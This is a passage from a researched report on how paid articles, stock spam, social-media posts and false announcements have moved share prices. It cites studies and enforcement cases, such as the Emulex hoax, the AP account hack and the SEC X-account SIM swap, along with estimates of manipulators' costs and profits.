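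Their other results don't depend on the day of publication. Companies that issued forecasts more often and wrote more readable annual reports had fewer flagged articles, and their trading volume and volatility mostly reacted less to those that did appear. In a University of Colorado Boulder (2025) account of the research, Moss says investors react to false news because they rush to trade before anyone else, without verifying what they have read.

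One Seeking Alpha author disputed a paid article about Galena by linking to the company's filings and press releases and reproducing parts of them. According to Liu and Moss, the stock fell by 20% after the rebuttal appeared. Anyone could have read those filings, but the paid articles had gone largely unchallenged for months.

AI-written text is not a reliable warning sign either. In a working paper, the economist David Hirshleifer reports that the tone of AI-written articles on Seeking Alpha predicts the direction of returns, and that these articles are associated with better-informed trading by retail investors. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum, greater use of AI precedes heavier trading and larger price swings. A filter that rejected everything written by AI would therefore remove useful analysis from Seeking Alpha along with any paid promotion.

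### Attacks on larger companies

Writers can also profit from negative articles by selling a stock short, or buying put options, which gain value when the stock falls, and then publishing an attack. The best evidence on larger companies comes from *Short and Distort* (Mitts, 2020), which studied Seeking Alpha articles from 2010 to 2017 that recommended betting against companies worth at least $2 billion. Mitts used a matched sample of 2,900 articles to compare authors who wrote under pen names with authors who used their real names.

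Prices fell by about 1% around both kinds of article, after allowing for the market and other common influences on returns. After the pseudonymous attacks, prices then recovered about a third of the loss, which shrank from a cumulative 1.06% two trading days after publication to 0.73% after five. Mitts found no such reversal after attacks under real names. He puts the total mispricing from 1,720 pseudonymous attacks at $20.1 billion, or nearly $12 million each. This is a change in the companies' market value, and the attackers' profits would have been a small fraction of it. A short seller needs a $1 million position to make $10,000 from a 1% fall, before trading costs.

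An article attacking Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, produced a much larger fall. SkyTides published it on 29 November 2016, accusing the company's chief executive of misconduct. The stock dropped about 7% in three days, from $35.21 to $32.77, but by 5 December it was above its original price. Someone had bought a large number of put options the day before publication. Mitts found no clear false statement of fact in the article, because SkyTides had written carefully about "evidence" and allegations.

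The same pattern of options trading appeared across the sample. Demand for put options jumped around publication, and demand for call options, which gain value when a stock rises, increased two to five days later as prices recovered. Few people other than the author could have known when an article would appear. But Mitts cannot show that the authors were trading. He also discloses that he consults on litigation about such campaigns.

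Why do investors keep listening to people who hide their names? Mitts uses a model by the economists Benabou and Laroque. A share will pay either $1 or nothing, with equal probability, so it starts at $0.50. An author has private information that is correct with probability p. Readers think there is a probability ρ that the author always reports it honestly, and that otherwise the author does so only with probability q. The probability that the author's message will prove correct is

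π = ρp + (1 − ρ)[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

If p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, then π = 0.7, and a negative article cuts the price from $0.50 to $0.30. If the article proves wrong, ρ falls by Bayes' rule to (1 − p)ρ ÷ (1 − π), or about 0.17, and the author's next negative article cuts the price only to $0.43. But an author who starts again under a new name regains the original ρ and can again cut the price by 20 cents.

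Mitts's data fit this account. The reversals and the suspicious options trading came mainly when an author had no history, or no history of attacks that reversed. Pseudonymous authors were also more likely to stop publishing after the market stopped reacting to them. Lidingo's writers wanted to build up a new account's credibility before using it for clients, but Mitts counts 182 attacks by first-time authors around which the stock fell by more than 3%. Some of those stocks would have fallen anyway, so this is only weak evidence that a new account is enough to move a price.

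Some research finds pen names less effective. Institutional Investor's *Secretly Insiders Are Likely Promoting Their Companies on Seeking Alpha* describes a study by Dyer and Kim, who found significantly more anonymous articles about a company before its managers traded its shares. They infer that insiders probably wrote some of them. But investors discounted anonymous research, partly because they doubted its credibility. Unlike Mitts, who looked only at attacks, Dyer and Kim looked at anonymous research in general. Perhaps readers more readily believe that a critic has an honest reason to hide, such as fear of a lawsuit.

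In 2018 an author using the name Rota Fortunae suggested that Farmland Partners, a smaller company, might have made up most of its earnings and was at risk of insolvency. Its stock fell about 40% in a single day, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. That loss was tens of millions of dollars, so the company was worth far less than the $2 billion minimum in Mitts's sample. Farmland Partners sued, and Liu and Moss report that it won after three years. Mitts also mentions Chromadex, which lost $100 million of market value in one day after a pseudonymous attack. Lawyers and researchers pick cases like these because the falls were so large. Mitts's average of 1% is a better guide to the usual effect of an attack on a larger company.

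No study has tested attacks on large companies and praise of them in the same way, so we can't conclude that only attacks move their share prices. The SEC's cases contained no paid praise of large companies. Kogan and colleagues found no price effect at large companies from the flagged articles, but they could not reliably separate praise from criticism in them. A rise after favourable articles and a fall after hostile ones could have cancelled out. The researchers also measured returns from the day after publication over periods of 50 days or more, so they would probably have missed a 1% fall that partly reversed within a week.

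There is still a practical reason to expect more attacks than paid praise at large companies. An attacker can use options to profit from a small price move, and options are often unavailable for the smallest stocks. Mitts also confirmed with third parties that Seeking Alpha was an important news source for algorithmic trading during these years. Some of the reaction to these attacks may therefore have come from software, but he did not measure how much.

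### Trust in the website after exposure

Barron's, Fortune and other publications exposed the Galena promotion in February and March 2014, and on 17 March the company disclosed that the SEC was investigating. Kogan and colleagues compared the six months before February with the six months after March. Investors reacted less to all articles on the affected websites, including honest ones. In the published version, trading volume at small companies declined by 23.5% and volatility by 1.3%. The estimated fall in small companies' volume response was about 35% in the 2019 working paper.

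The working paper reports that after the scandal investors also traded less on articles from Motley Fool, which had no part in it, and on articles about large companies, which the paid writers had not covered. Their reactions to press releases, SEC filings and articles in the *Wall Street Journal* and *New York Times* hardly changed, so a general loss of interest in news is a less likely explanation. Authors with more followers or a longer record of articles lost less of their influence. Commenters used the words "fake" and "fraud" slightly more often after the scandal, but over the whole period these words were no more common under flagged articles than under those labelled genuine.

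Dyer and Kim found that investors discounted anonymous research less after Seeking Alpha began to tighten its checks on anonymous contributors in 2014. Better checks make it harder for a promoter to get an account, but they also make any article the promoter does publish more persuasive.

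## Spam, paid influencers and chat groups: prices and results

Stock promoters relied heavily on spam email in the mid-2000s. Spam only had to get past a filter, not an editor as on Seeking Alpha, and a sender whose messages mostly failed could send millions more. Researchers who collected the emails could date each campaign and compare it with trading records, and a later study of a German bank's customers counted the people who bought promoted stocks. Together, these studies allow a rough estimate of what a promoter paid for each buyer.

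### What senders charged and what clients paid

*Spam Works* (Frieder and Zittrain, 2007) describes how spammers cut their costs after 2002 by working with virus writers to send email through millions of infected home computers. In the following years, delivery sold for an estimated $80 or less per million messages. Unlike spam for pills or watches, stock spam needed no website or payment system, because readers bought the stock through ordinary brokers, so the authorities had little to trace.

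Most of the cost of spam fell on people other than the spammers. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam of all kinds cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is a ratio of about 100 to 1, without counting costs outside the United States.

Clients paid promoters much more than $80. *Gambling in Penny Stocks* (Hu, McInish and Zeng, 2010) sorted about 41,000 stock emails from 2004 to 2007 into 580 campaigns, treating a gap of more than five days as the end of a campaign. In 231 campaigns, the small print gave the promoter's fee in dollars. These fees ranged from $200 to $425,000, with a median of $10,000 and a mean of $20,029. Jerome Wenger had quoted $15,000 for his newsletter and radio show a decade earlier, which is between the median and the mean.

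Promoters disclosed being paid in shares in 57 campaigns, and the median payment was 325,000 shares. That payment would be worth about $169,000 at 52 cents a share, the approximate average price in a closely related sample. The true value may be lower, because the companies that paid in shares may have had lower-priced stock.

The promoters reported these fees themselves, and nobody audited them. The fees must also have covered more than sending email, because $10,000 would have delivered at least 125 million messages at the going rate. The rest presumably paid for the promoter's other publicity, legal risk and profit.

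Some of these promoters, like today's paid influencers, recommended stocks to an audience under a name of their own. In 246 of the campaigns, the sender appeared as a newsletter or research report. The name seems to have added little, since prices and trading reacted no more strongly to these campaigns than to the others.

### What spam did to prices

Frieder and Zittrain searched 1.8 million spam messages for stock tips and found more than 500 promoted stocks, all quoted on the Pink Sheets. They matched the emails with trading records from January 2004 to July 2005. In the half of campaigns where emailing was most concentrated, a spammer who bought the day before the campaign and sold on its busiest day would have gained 4.29% on average, before trading costs. Someone who bought on the busiest day and sold two days after the campaign ended would have lost 5.37%. Randomly chosen Pink Sheets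 stocks gained 2.44% over the same period.

Campaigns in general had smaller effects. *The Effect of Stock Spam on Financial Markets* (Böhme and Holz, 2006) found an abnormal return of 1.7% on the day of the spam, according to *Does pump and dump spam work?* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2006). The abnormal returns over the next four days were −0.9%, +0.9%, −1.1% and −0.9%, so the gain was gone by the fifth day. *The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 and stock spam emails* (Hu, McInish and Zeng, 2009) found a rise of 1.2% on the busiest day across 675 campaigns. Abnormal returns from that day until five days after the campaign totalled −10.7%.

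The wording of the emails made some difference. In the 2010 study, stocks rose 4.2% on the busiest day when the email gave a short-term price target and hardly at all when it did not. Claims of inside information or a good track record had no reliable effect. Returns were lower when the email reproduced a company's press release or the company had business abroad. But these features, together with the company's size and industry, explained less than 4% of the variation in returns. Promoters may also have given price targets mainly in the campaigns they pushed hardest, so adding a target to a weak campaign might not have helped.

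The emails' share of any price rise is harder to measure. Frieder and Zittrain point out that spammers may have started emailing after a price had already gone up, or may have pushed it up themselves by buying. Jonathan Lebed, whom the SEC pursued in 2000, bought 17% to 46% of a stock's volume for the day, sent out his touts the same day, and then placed orders to sell on the next day.

The evidence on trading volume is stronger. In Frieder and Zittrain's sample, one of the promoted stocks was the most heavily traded on 4% of days without spam and on 70% of days with it. Each additional email they recorded was associated with a rise in the day's return of 0.14 percentage points in 2004 but only 0.03 points in 2005, while the effect on volume grew from 0.68% to 1.16% per email. Frieder and Zittrain suggest that spammers had learned to sell more of their own shares as demand rose, which held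 the price down. If so, a campaign could succeed without moving the price much.

An SEC crackdown in March 2007, which suspended trading in 35 stocks, appeared to end spam's effect on prices. The number of stock emails in Hu and colleagues' collection fell from 51 a day to 8, and prices no longer rose on the busiest day. But only 35 campaigns came after the crackdown, too few to show that spam had stopped working. *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?* (Leuz, Meyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the crackdown led to more stock spam outside the United States, and that in 2007 spammers got past most filters by putting their text into images and PDF files.

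### Why a small price rise was enough

A price rise of 4.29% would not have paid for much promotion. A spammer who spent $800 to send ten million emails would have needed about $18,600 of stock to recover that sum from the price rise alone. On the days with the heaviest spam in Frieder and Zittrain's data, average trading in a promoted stock was about $3,400. A client who paid the median fee of $10,000 would have needed to sell $233,000 of stock. Trading was heavier in Hu and colleagues' sample, but that amount still exceeds the roughly $217,000 traded on an average day with spam.

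The fees make sense if the clients got their shares for almost nothing, as in the private deals that the SEC describes. Nearly all the money from each sale is then profit, so the client needs buyers more than a higher price. In Hu and colleagues' sample, average trading was about $139,000 higher on days with spam than on ordinary days. Part of that gap may exist because heavily traded stocks were promoted by spam on more days. Still, a client with free shares could have covered a $10,000 fee with a small fraction of the extra trading.

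The SEC's case over Enzolytics, a drug company, is a recent example of how cheaply sellers can get their shares. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for July 2026* (2026) summarises the allegations. Twelve defendants allegedly hid their control of the company, sold its shares to retail investors and made about $92 million. The chief executive's daughter, then a college student, received a contract to provide biology-related analysis in return for 462 million shares. The SEC alleges that she and her father used false documents to obtain 231 million shares they could sell freely, and that another defendant sold millions of these and passed at least $7.1 million to her. In July 2026 a court entered the first settlements in the case, with the father and daughter, who neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

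The defendants allegedly received $92 million for their shares. The return on promotion can't be calculated because the amount spent on publicity is unknown.

### Who bought, and what they lost

Leuz and colleagues combined data on 470 schemes promoted in Germany between 2002 and 2015 with the trades of about 113,000 randomly chosen customers of an online bank. Promoters most often used email and newsletters. Over those years, 8,584 customers, or 7.6%, bought at least one promoted stock within 60 days of the start of its campaign.

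Most of these purchases were linked to the promotions. The researchers matched promoted stocks with others whose prices had followed a similar path, and customers' buying jumped only in the promoted ones. Customers put 345% more money into the promoted stocks in the 60 days after a campaign began than in the 60 days before. Prices did not jump at the same time, which fits the idea that promotion mainly supplies buyers. However, many of the start dates were accurate only to the month, which could have blurred a sudden move.

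In many schemes the stock price was already climbing before the publicity began. Promoters often arranged this through wash trades, buying and selling among accounts they controlled. Shares in BAR.bra Mining Group, for example, had risen since their launch on Frankfurt's Open Market, and newsletters cited that rise when they began recommending the stock on 10 January 2008. The price gained another 26% in five days to reach €0.87, then fell to €0.29 within a week. Three months later it was €0.04.

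Buyers put an average of €6,449 into a scheme, about 11% of their portfolios, and lost 28% relative to the market. That loss is around five times what Frieder and Zittrain estimated, largely because they assumed that buyers sold within days. German investors held half of their purchases for more than two weeks, and the average holding period was 71 days. Even so, many investors sold before the worst of the fall. Someone who held the median promoted stock for 120 days would have lost about two-thirds of their money.

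Leuz and colleagues estimate that the average scheme cost German investors at least €1.45 million. They scaled up from the bank's share of online brokerage accounts, about 4%, assuming that customers elsewhere behaved the same way. The estimate excludes customers of traditional banks, who held 90% of German accounts but may have responded less. Some of the money went to other investors who sold in time rather than to promoters.

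Age, sex and other personal details explained only 2% of the variation in who bought. Adding what each investor already owned raised that to 8.7%. Buyers tended to hold more penny stocks and fewer shares in large companies. After buying into a scheme, ordinary investors reduced their holdings of large companies and mutual funds, and were more likely to leave the stock market.

### The cost of a buyer

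Frieder and Zittrain roughly estimated how many people responded to spam. Trading in China World Trade, the most heavily promoted stock in their sample, reached $36,842 on the day it was spammed most. If each buyer spent $100, there were about 360 buyers, and if the spammers sent ten million emails, 36 people responded per million. At $80 per million emails, each buyer cost the spammers about $2.20.

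The calculation treats every purchase that day as a response to spam, and both the $100 and the ten million are guesses. If the buyers had each invested as much as the average German participant, there would have been only about five of them, at $160 each.

The German data include a better count of buyers but no fees. Among schemes that attracted any of the bank's customers, the average drew 49 of them and the median drew 13. Dividing by the bank's 4% share gives about 1,200 online investors for the average scheme and 325 for the median one. If these promoters charged $10,000, the median fee in the American spam, the fee came to about $8 per buyer in the average scheme and $31 in the median one.

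Perhaps a fifth of the purchases would have happened without the campaign, judging by how much money customers were putting into the same stocks beforehand. That raises the cost of each additional buyer to about $10 and $40. Some promoters probably paid far more, since 18% of the schemes attracted none of the bank's customers.

These estimates of the cost per changed decision combine American prices with German behaviour. They describe people and don't carry over directly to agents. A trading agent that reads news sites and social media would never see an email in its owner's spam folder, while an agent with access to the inbox might read every message that passed the filter.

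### Joining a pump knowingly

Many of the spam emails disclosed a conflict of interest. The small print often said that a third party had paid the sender and that either of them might be selling the stock during the campaign. Hu and colleagues found some such disclosure in about 60% of the emails in their 2009 study and concluded that it weakened the effect. This was true of trading volume, which rose less on the busiest day when the emails disclosed a conflict, but not of prices. Stocks promoted only in emails with disclosures rose 1.0% that day, while those promoted only in emails without them fell 0.4%. The 2010 study found no reliable difference between campaigns that disclosed a dollar fee and those that did not.

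Perhaps few recipients read the small print. But Frieder and Zittrain suggest that even someone who knows a tip is worthless may buy the stock, expecting other recipients to push the price higher. Such a buyer is betting on buying before they do. The email is useful to that person because many others received it at the same time, and its claims about the company hardly matter.

About 29% of the German purchases made money, with an average gain of 27%. Purchases overall lost an average of 25% before adjusting for the market, so the losing ones must have lost about 46% on average. To break even with gains and losses of that size, a buyer would need a 63% chance of making money, more than twice the actual proportion.

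About 15% of participants joined four or more schemes, and they lost an average of 24%. They may have been overconfident about getting out in time, or they may have had a taste for gambling. Leuz and colleagues mention Matthew Fromm, a telecom broker who traded promoted penny stocks in the evenings and called them "Lotto Picks". He hoped for a large gain and accepted that he might lose everything he put in.

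About a fifth of the participants were day traders or others who usually held stocks only briefly. They invested more than other participants, sold sooner and did better. When BaFin, the German financial regulator, announced that a promotion was fraudulent, ordinary investors sharply reduced their trading in the stock, but frequent traders hardly reacted, which suggests that many of them already knew about the fraud.

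The organisers of crypto pump groups on the messaging app Telegram tell members in advance when a pump will start, but name the coin only at that moment. They don't need to claim anything about its value. Members race to buy before one another, and the organisers can buy before any of them because they already know the name. Leuz and colleagues cite research by Dhawan and Putniņš that found pump-and-dump price patterns in crypto assets too.

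Content can therefore bring buyers together without deceiving them about the scheme, although it may leave them too optimistic about their own chances. An agent whose owner has told it to follow short-term price moves might likewise recognize a promotion and buy anyway. Better fraud detection would not prevent that trade unless the agent also had a rule against buying promoted stocks.

### Posts that reach people through search

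Promoters have also moved to Twitter and Reddit, where they can cheaply reach people who never gave out an email address. A study by Renault of Twitter posts about small companies, cited by Leuz and colleagues, found that unusually heavy posting about a stock was associated with the price pattern of a pump-and-dump.

*Cashtag piggybacking* (2018) examines 9 million tweets about stocks on the five main US markets. A cashtag is a ticker symbol with a dollar sign in front, which users can click to find posts about that stock. The study found coordinated accounts that put the cashtags of obscure stocks in the same posts as those of popular ones, so anyone who looked up the popular stock would also see the obscure one.

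Adding a cashtag costs nothing, and the trick depends more on how the website selects posts than on their content, so it could work on software as well as on people. An agent that retrieved recent posts about a large company could receive the same tweets, but the trick would succeed only if the agent then acted on a stock it had not asked about.

### Cost and effect by channel

The figures in the table come from different countries, periods and kinds of company, and the researchers measured returns over different lengths of time. A low promotion price in one row and a large stock price move in another therefore do not show that moving a stock is cheap.

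| Channel | Paid for content | Audience or buyers | Price | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, the more concentrated half of campaigns (Frieder and Zittrain) | About $80 or less per million emails | Perhaps 36 buyers per million emails | Up 4.3% by the busiest day | Buyers on that day lost 5.4% |
| Spam with a disclosed dollar fee (Hu and colleagues) | Median $10,000 | Unknown | Up about 2% on the busiest day | Buyers on that day, as prices then fell about 4% across all campaigns |
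| German schemes, mostly by email and newsletter (Leuz and colleagues) | Unknown | Median of 13 buyers among 113,000 bank customers | Median fall of about two-thirds in 120 days | Buyers lost 28% on average |
| Newsletter and radio show (Wenger) | $15,000 quoted, paid in shares worth nearly $100,000 | Unknown | Effect of the promotion unknown | Listeners who bought while he sold |
| Paid articles on Seeking Alpha | $300 to a writer, about $5,300 from Galena to Lidingo | 6,658 views in two days for one article | Up 8% over six months at the smallest companies | Late buyers, as the rise reversed within a year |
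| Enzolytics (Morrison Foerster) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Retail investors, who allegedly bought the defendants' shares in a $92 million scheme |

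## False announcements and the machines that read them

Spam and paid articles mostly moved the smallest stocks, but false announcements have moved the share prices of billion-dollar companies and, at least twice, the whole US stock market. Most of these announcements seemed to come from an institution that investors trusted, such as a company, a news agency or a regulator. Their effects usually faded within minutes because the institution could issue a denial that investors also trusted.

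### A press release and a takeover filing

Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student in California, had recently worked for Internet Wire, a company that distributes press releases. According to the SEC (2000), in August 2000 he sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, a technology company, at an average of $80. The price then rose above $113, leaving him with a paper loss of more than $97,000. On the evening of 24 August, he used a college computer to email Internet Wire a press release, posing as an Emulex representative. He wrote that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts, that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its profit as a loss.

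Internet Wire issued the release at 9:30 the next morning, but the stock collapsed only after a news service ran a headline based on it at 10:13. In the next 16 minutes the price fell from $103.94 to $43, and Emulex lost $2.2 billion of market value. Emulex told Nasdaq that the release was false, Nasdaq halted trading, and the stock ended the day at $105.75.

Jakob closed his short position just before the halt, making over $54,000. Minutes later he bought 3,500 shares, which he sold the following Monday for a profit of over $186,000. More than three-quarters of his gain came from the recovery, which he could predict because he knew the news was false. The email cost him nothing, but he must have paid about $184,000 for the shares if he sold them near Friday's closing price.

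The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) reports that a court made the defendant give up about $353,000, which covered his gains, the losses he had avoided and interest. He also had to pay a penalty of $102,642 and was sentenced to 44 months in prison.

Robert Murray, a mechanical engineer in Virginia, posted a false takeover offer on EDGAR, the SEC's database of company filings. He opened an account on 8 November 2016 and submitted the filing the next day, according to the Justice Department's *Virginia Man Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court*. In it, a fictitious firm called ABM Capital offered to buy the fitness tracker maker Fitbit for about $12.50 a share. The SEC (2017) alleged that Murray registered under the name of someone he had found on the internet and made it look as if he was connecting from another state.

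When the filing became public on 10 November, Fitbit rose from $8.55 to a high of about $9.27, which briefly added over $100 million to its market value. Investors seem to have doubted the offer even though it appeared in an official database, since it was 46% above the previous close and the price rose only 8%. If they expected the stock to return to $8.55 without a takeover, the high implies that they gave the bid about an 18% chance (the $0.72 rise divided by the $3.95 premium).

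Murray made about $3,100 on call options he had bought minutes before the filing. His partner, Mark Burns, made about $13,000. The SEC (2018) described this as a 350% profit, which implies that Burns's options had cost roughly $3,700. Murray received a two-year prison sentence, according to the SEC's *Robert W. Murray* (2018).

### Imitated and hijacked accounts

James Craig, a trader in Scotland, had no access to a trusted channel, so in January 2013 he opened two Twitter accounts that imitated the research firms Muddy Waters and Citron Research. The accounts used the firms' logos and misspelled versions of their names. The SEC's complaint (2015) describes what followed.

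On 29 January, Craig posed as Muddy Waters and tweeted that the Justice Department was investigating Audience, a noise-suppression company. He posted eight tweets between 11:44 and 1:09. The price started to fall sharply only at 2:19, perhaps because the claim first had to reach someone with a larger following. Three minutes later it was about 28% below its level at the first tweet, and the drop triggered an automatic trading halt on Nasdaq. The real Muddy Waters called the tweets a hoax at 2:30, and by 2:38 the stock had recovered almost completely.

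The next day Craig posed as Citron and tweeted that the Food and Drug Administration had seized trial papers from Sarepta, a drug company. Trading picked up within three minutes and the price fell 16%. Five minutes later the price had recovered most of the loss, although Sarepta did not comment until the evening.

Craig earned $97 from the two hoaxes, while investors who sold at the depressed prices lost about $1.5 million. He had not sold either stock short. He tried to buy at the bottom but missed it by waiting about ten minutes after the falls began. He put only $3,549 into Audience and $19,537 into Sarepta. Even if he had sold those amounts short at the top and closed the positions at the bottom, he would have made only about $4,200. He eventually consented to pay $217, according to the SEC's *Court Enters Final Judgment Against James Alan Craig* (2019).

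In July 2013 Craig used the fake Muddy Waters account again to claim that federal authorities would investigate Intuitive Surgical, which makes surgical robots. The market did not react. Muddy Waters had exposed the account in January, so this fits Mitts's finding that authors lose influence after investors discover their deception, though one failed hoax is weak evidence.

The Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported the Syrian government, took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency. On 23 April 2013 they used it to post a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The group relied on spear-phishing, sending deceptive messages to chosen people to get their passwords, according to the Justice Department's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*. Another department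 release, *Two Members of Syrian Electronic Army Indicted for Conspiracy*, lists the AP among the group's targets.

Wang and Saxena report that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. The figure comes from a Reuters estimate of $136.5 billion, according to KQED, which also reports that the main indexes fell about 1%. The AP and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered. The incident lasted about ten minutes, according to Risk Management Magazine's *Too Fast for the Market* (2013). The hackers' aims were political, and prosecutors did not accuse them of trading on the tweet.

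The people who hijacked the SEC's account on X did intend to move a price. At 4:11 pm on 9 January 2024, they posted that the SEC had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin (SEC, 2024). At 4:26, SEC chair Gary Gensler posted from his own account that the announcement was false. Bitcoin had risen nearly 3%, from about $46,730 to just below $48,000, and then fell to around $45,200, according to Fortune (2025). The SEC approved the funds the next day, which helps explain why people believed the post.

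The hijackers got into the SEC's X account through the telephone number linked to it. One of them had identified the person whose number it was, according to the Justice Department's *Guilty Plea in Hacking of the SEC’s X Account*. Eric Council printed a fake identity card in that person's name and used it to get a replacement SIM card from an AT&T store. He put the card in a newly bought iPhone, received the password reset codes, passed them on, and returned the phone for cash. The SEC had made this easier in July 2023, when its staff asked X to turn off the account's second login check because they were having trouble getting in. Nobody turned it back on.

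Council admitted to receiving about $50,000 for SIM swaps over six months. His fee for the SEC swap could not have been more than that, but the figure excludes the work of finding the right telephone number. It is not known how much his partners made from trading. The Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account* reports that he got 14 months in prison and had to forfeit the $50,000.

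### Two false alarms without a forger

In September 2008 an old newspaper article cut the value of United Airlines' parent company by three-quarters for a few minutes, though nobody had meant to deceive anyone. The *Chicago Tribune* had published it in December 2002, when the company filed for bankruptcy, and a copy remained on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. According to the Los Angeles Times' *United it fell*, someone looking up airline cancellation policies late at night came across that copy.

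Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstruct the rest from press reports. On Sunday 7 September the article apparently entered the *Sun-Sentinel*'s list of most viewed business stories. A Google News program that scans websites for new articles found it there and added it to Google's index. The article apparently had no date showing that it was from 2002. On Monday an employee of a financial information company found it while searching for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to the Bloomberg Professional service, which many traders use.

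| Time on 8 September | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The employee sends the summary to Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price begins to drop sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline citing the article appears on Bloomberg News | |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg posts a correction | |
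| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92, down 11.2% from Friday |

Schaper reported for NPR that the researcher's employer insisted the story carried the date 8 September 2008, while a Tribune spokesman replied that its content was clearly from 2002. The article did contain a clue to its age, since it gave United's share price as 97 cents when the stock was trading at around $12. More than half of the recovery from $3 to $11.85 took place before the halt, so some traders were already buying before United's denial reached Bloomberg.

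The rest of the recovery was slower. Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the stock would have done without the false story, using a market model that also included airline stock returns and the price of oil. United was still more than two standard deviations below the estimate after three trading sessions and didn't reach it until the seventh day. American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell by 26% to 32% at their lowest and recovered similarly.

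It is unclear why this took a week when everyone knew the story was false. *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* (2011) tested whether the stock had become harder to trade, and whether United was unusually exposed to fears about the banks in the week before Lehman Brothers failed. Neither explanation fitted the data, and the paper left the question open. Unrelated bad news about the company could also have held the price down. The evidence from the other four airlines makes that less likely, but it is weaker than four independent tests would be because airline stocks tend to move together.

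Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper (2014), in *Sell the rumour, buy the fact?*, put the total fall in the value of airlines and United's suppliers at $4.2 billion. They found the other companies rebounded quickly. They studied broad industry indexes, whereas Carvalho and colleagues followed individual airlines.

A forger could easily have copied the first steps. If a few late-night visits really put a six-year-old article on the most viewed list, anyone could have done the same on purpose with a few clicks. They would not have had to write anything false, because every sentence in the article was true when the *Tribune* printed it.

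The false tariff report of 7 April 2025 began with a misunderstanding. Stocks were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs, and his adviser Kevin Hassett had given an interview that morning. About two hours later, an X account called Hammer Capital, with 800 followers, posted the first false report that Euronews (2025) could trace. A larger account, Walter Bloomberg, then posted that Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. Both accounts had X's blue verification tick, but neither belonged to an established news organisation.

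At about 10:15 an anchor on the business channel CNBC read the headline aloud and said the channel would try to find its source, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. A CNBC employee wrongly believed that colleagues had confirmed the headline, and by 10:18 the channel was showing it as a banner. Reuters sent it out at 10:20, citing CNBC. The Walter Bloomberg post had cited Reuters, so anyone who checked Reuters after 10:20 would have found what looked like confirmation.

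Stock values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Michigan Public (2025). Reuters had not yet published anything, and CNBC's banner appeared only at the end of those ten minutes. CNBC later said it had been chasing the news behind the market's moves, so the rise in prices may have made the headline seem more credible to the journalists who repeated it. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes an 8% swing in about half an hour. The White House denied the report. CNBC corrected it on air within about 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact, and Reuters withdrew its story.

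The AP tweet had moved the market by about 1%. The later error started with a much less trusted account but had a far larger effect, probably because investors were so anxious for news about tariffs.

### News-reading software before language models

Trading firms used software to read the news well before they had language models. Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold versions of their articles that programs could process, as Fortune (2013) explained after the AP hoax. The services scored how positive or negative individual words were, and a program added up the scores to classify an article as good or bad for a company. From 2009, the firm Streambase let its clients feed tweets into their trading programs. Chris Malloy, a Harvard professor, estimated in 2012 that nearly a third of high-frequency trading firms were considering adding material such as news articles to their algorithms.

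Counting words was crude, but some evidence supported it. Carvalho and colleagues cite research by Paul Tetlock and others, who found that a larger share of negative words in news about a company predicted lower earnings, and that prices took a day to react to them.

A program of this kind would have scored the AP tweet as very bad news. It might also have scored the denial as bad news, because a sentence saying there were no explosions and the president was not injured contains the same alarming words. A language model can tell the tweet from the denial, and it could also compare the 97 cents in the United article with the current share price. Neither ability would have helped much with the AP tweet, which was clear and plausible and came from the agency's real account.

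It is uncertain how much these programs contributed to the crash. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, thought that people had traded first. High-frequency firms reacted about 15 seconds after the tweet, although their algorithms usually respond within milliseconds, and most of those algorithms were written for scheduled news such as the monthly jobs figures. He thought that market-following algorithms then joined the selling. But software that waits for other accounts to repeat a story could also explain the 15-second delay. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* concludes more cautiously that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make causal claims difficult.

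It is also unknown whether people or programs sold United's stock. Google's program showed the old article to a person, who mistook it for new.

### What access cost and what forgers earned

| Case | Source of authority | Cost of access | Largest move | How long it lasted | Forgers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, 2000 | Press release service | An email | Down 59% | 16 minutes until the halt | Over $241,000 |
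| Audience, 2013 | Imitated research firm | A Twitter account | Down 28% | About 20 minutes | $9 |
| Sarepta, 2013 | Imitated research firm | A Twitter account | Down 16% | About 5 minutes | $88 |
| AP, 2013 | Hijacked account | Phishing, cost unknown | US market down about 1% | About 10 minutes | None alleged |
| Fitbit, 2016 | SEC filing | An email account and a stranger's name | Up 8% | Brief | About $16,100 for two people |
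| SEC, 2024 | Hijacked account | Up to $50,000 for the SIM swap | Bitcoin up nearly 3% | 15 minutes until the denial | Unknown |
| United, 2008 | Newspaper website and Bloomberg | None, an accident | Down 76% | Mostly 90 minutes, partly a week | No forger |
| Tariff pause, 2025 | CNBC and Reuters | None, an error | 8% swing in the US market | About 30 minutes | No forger |

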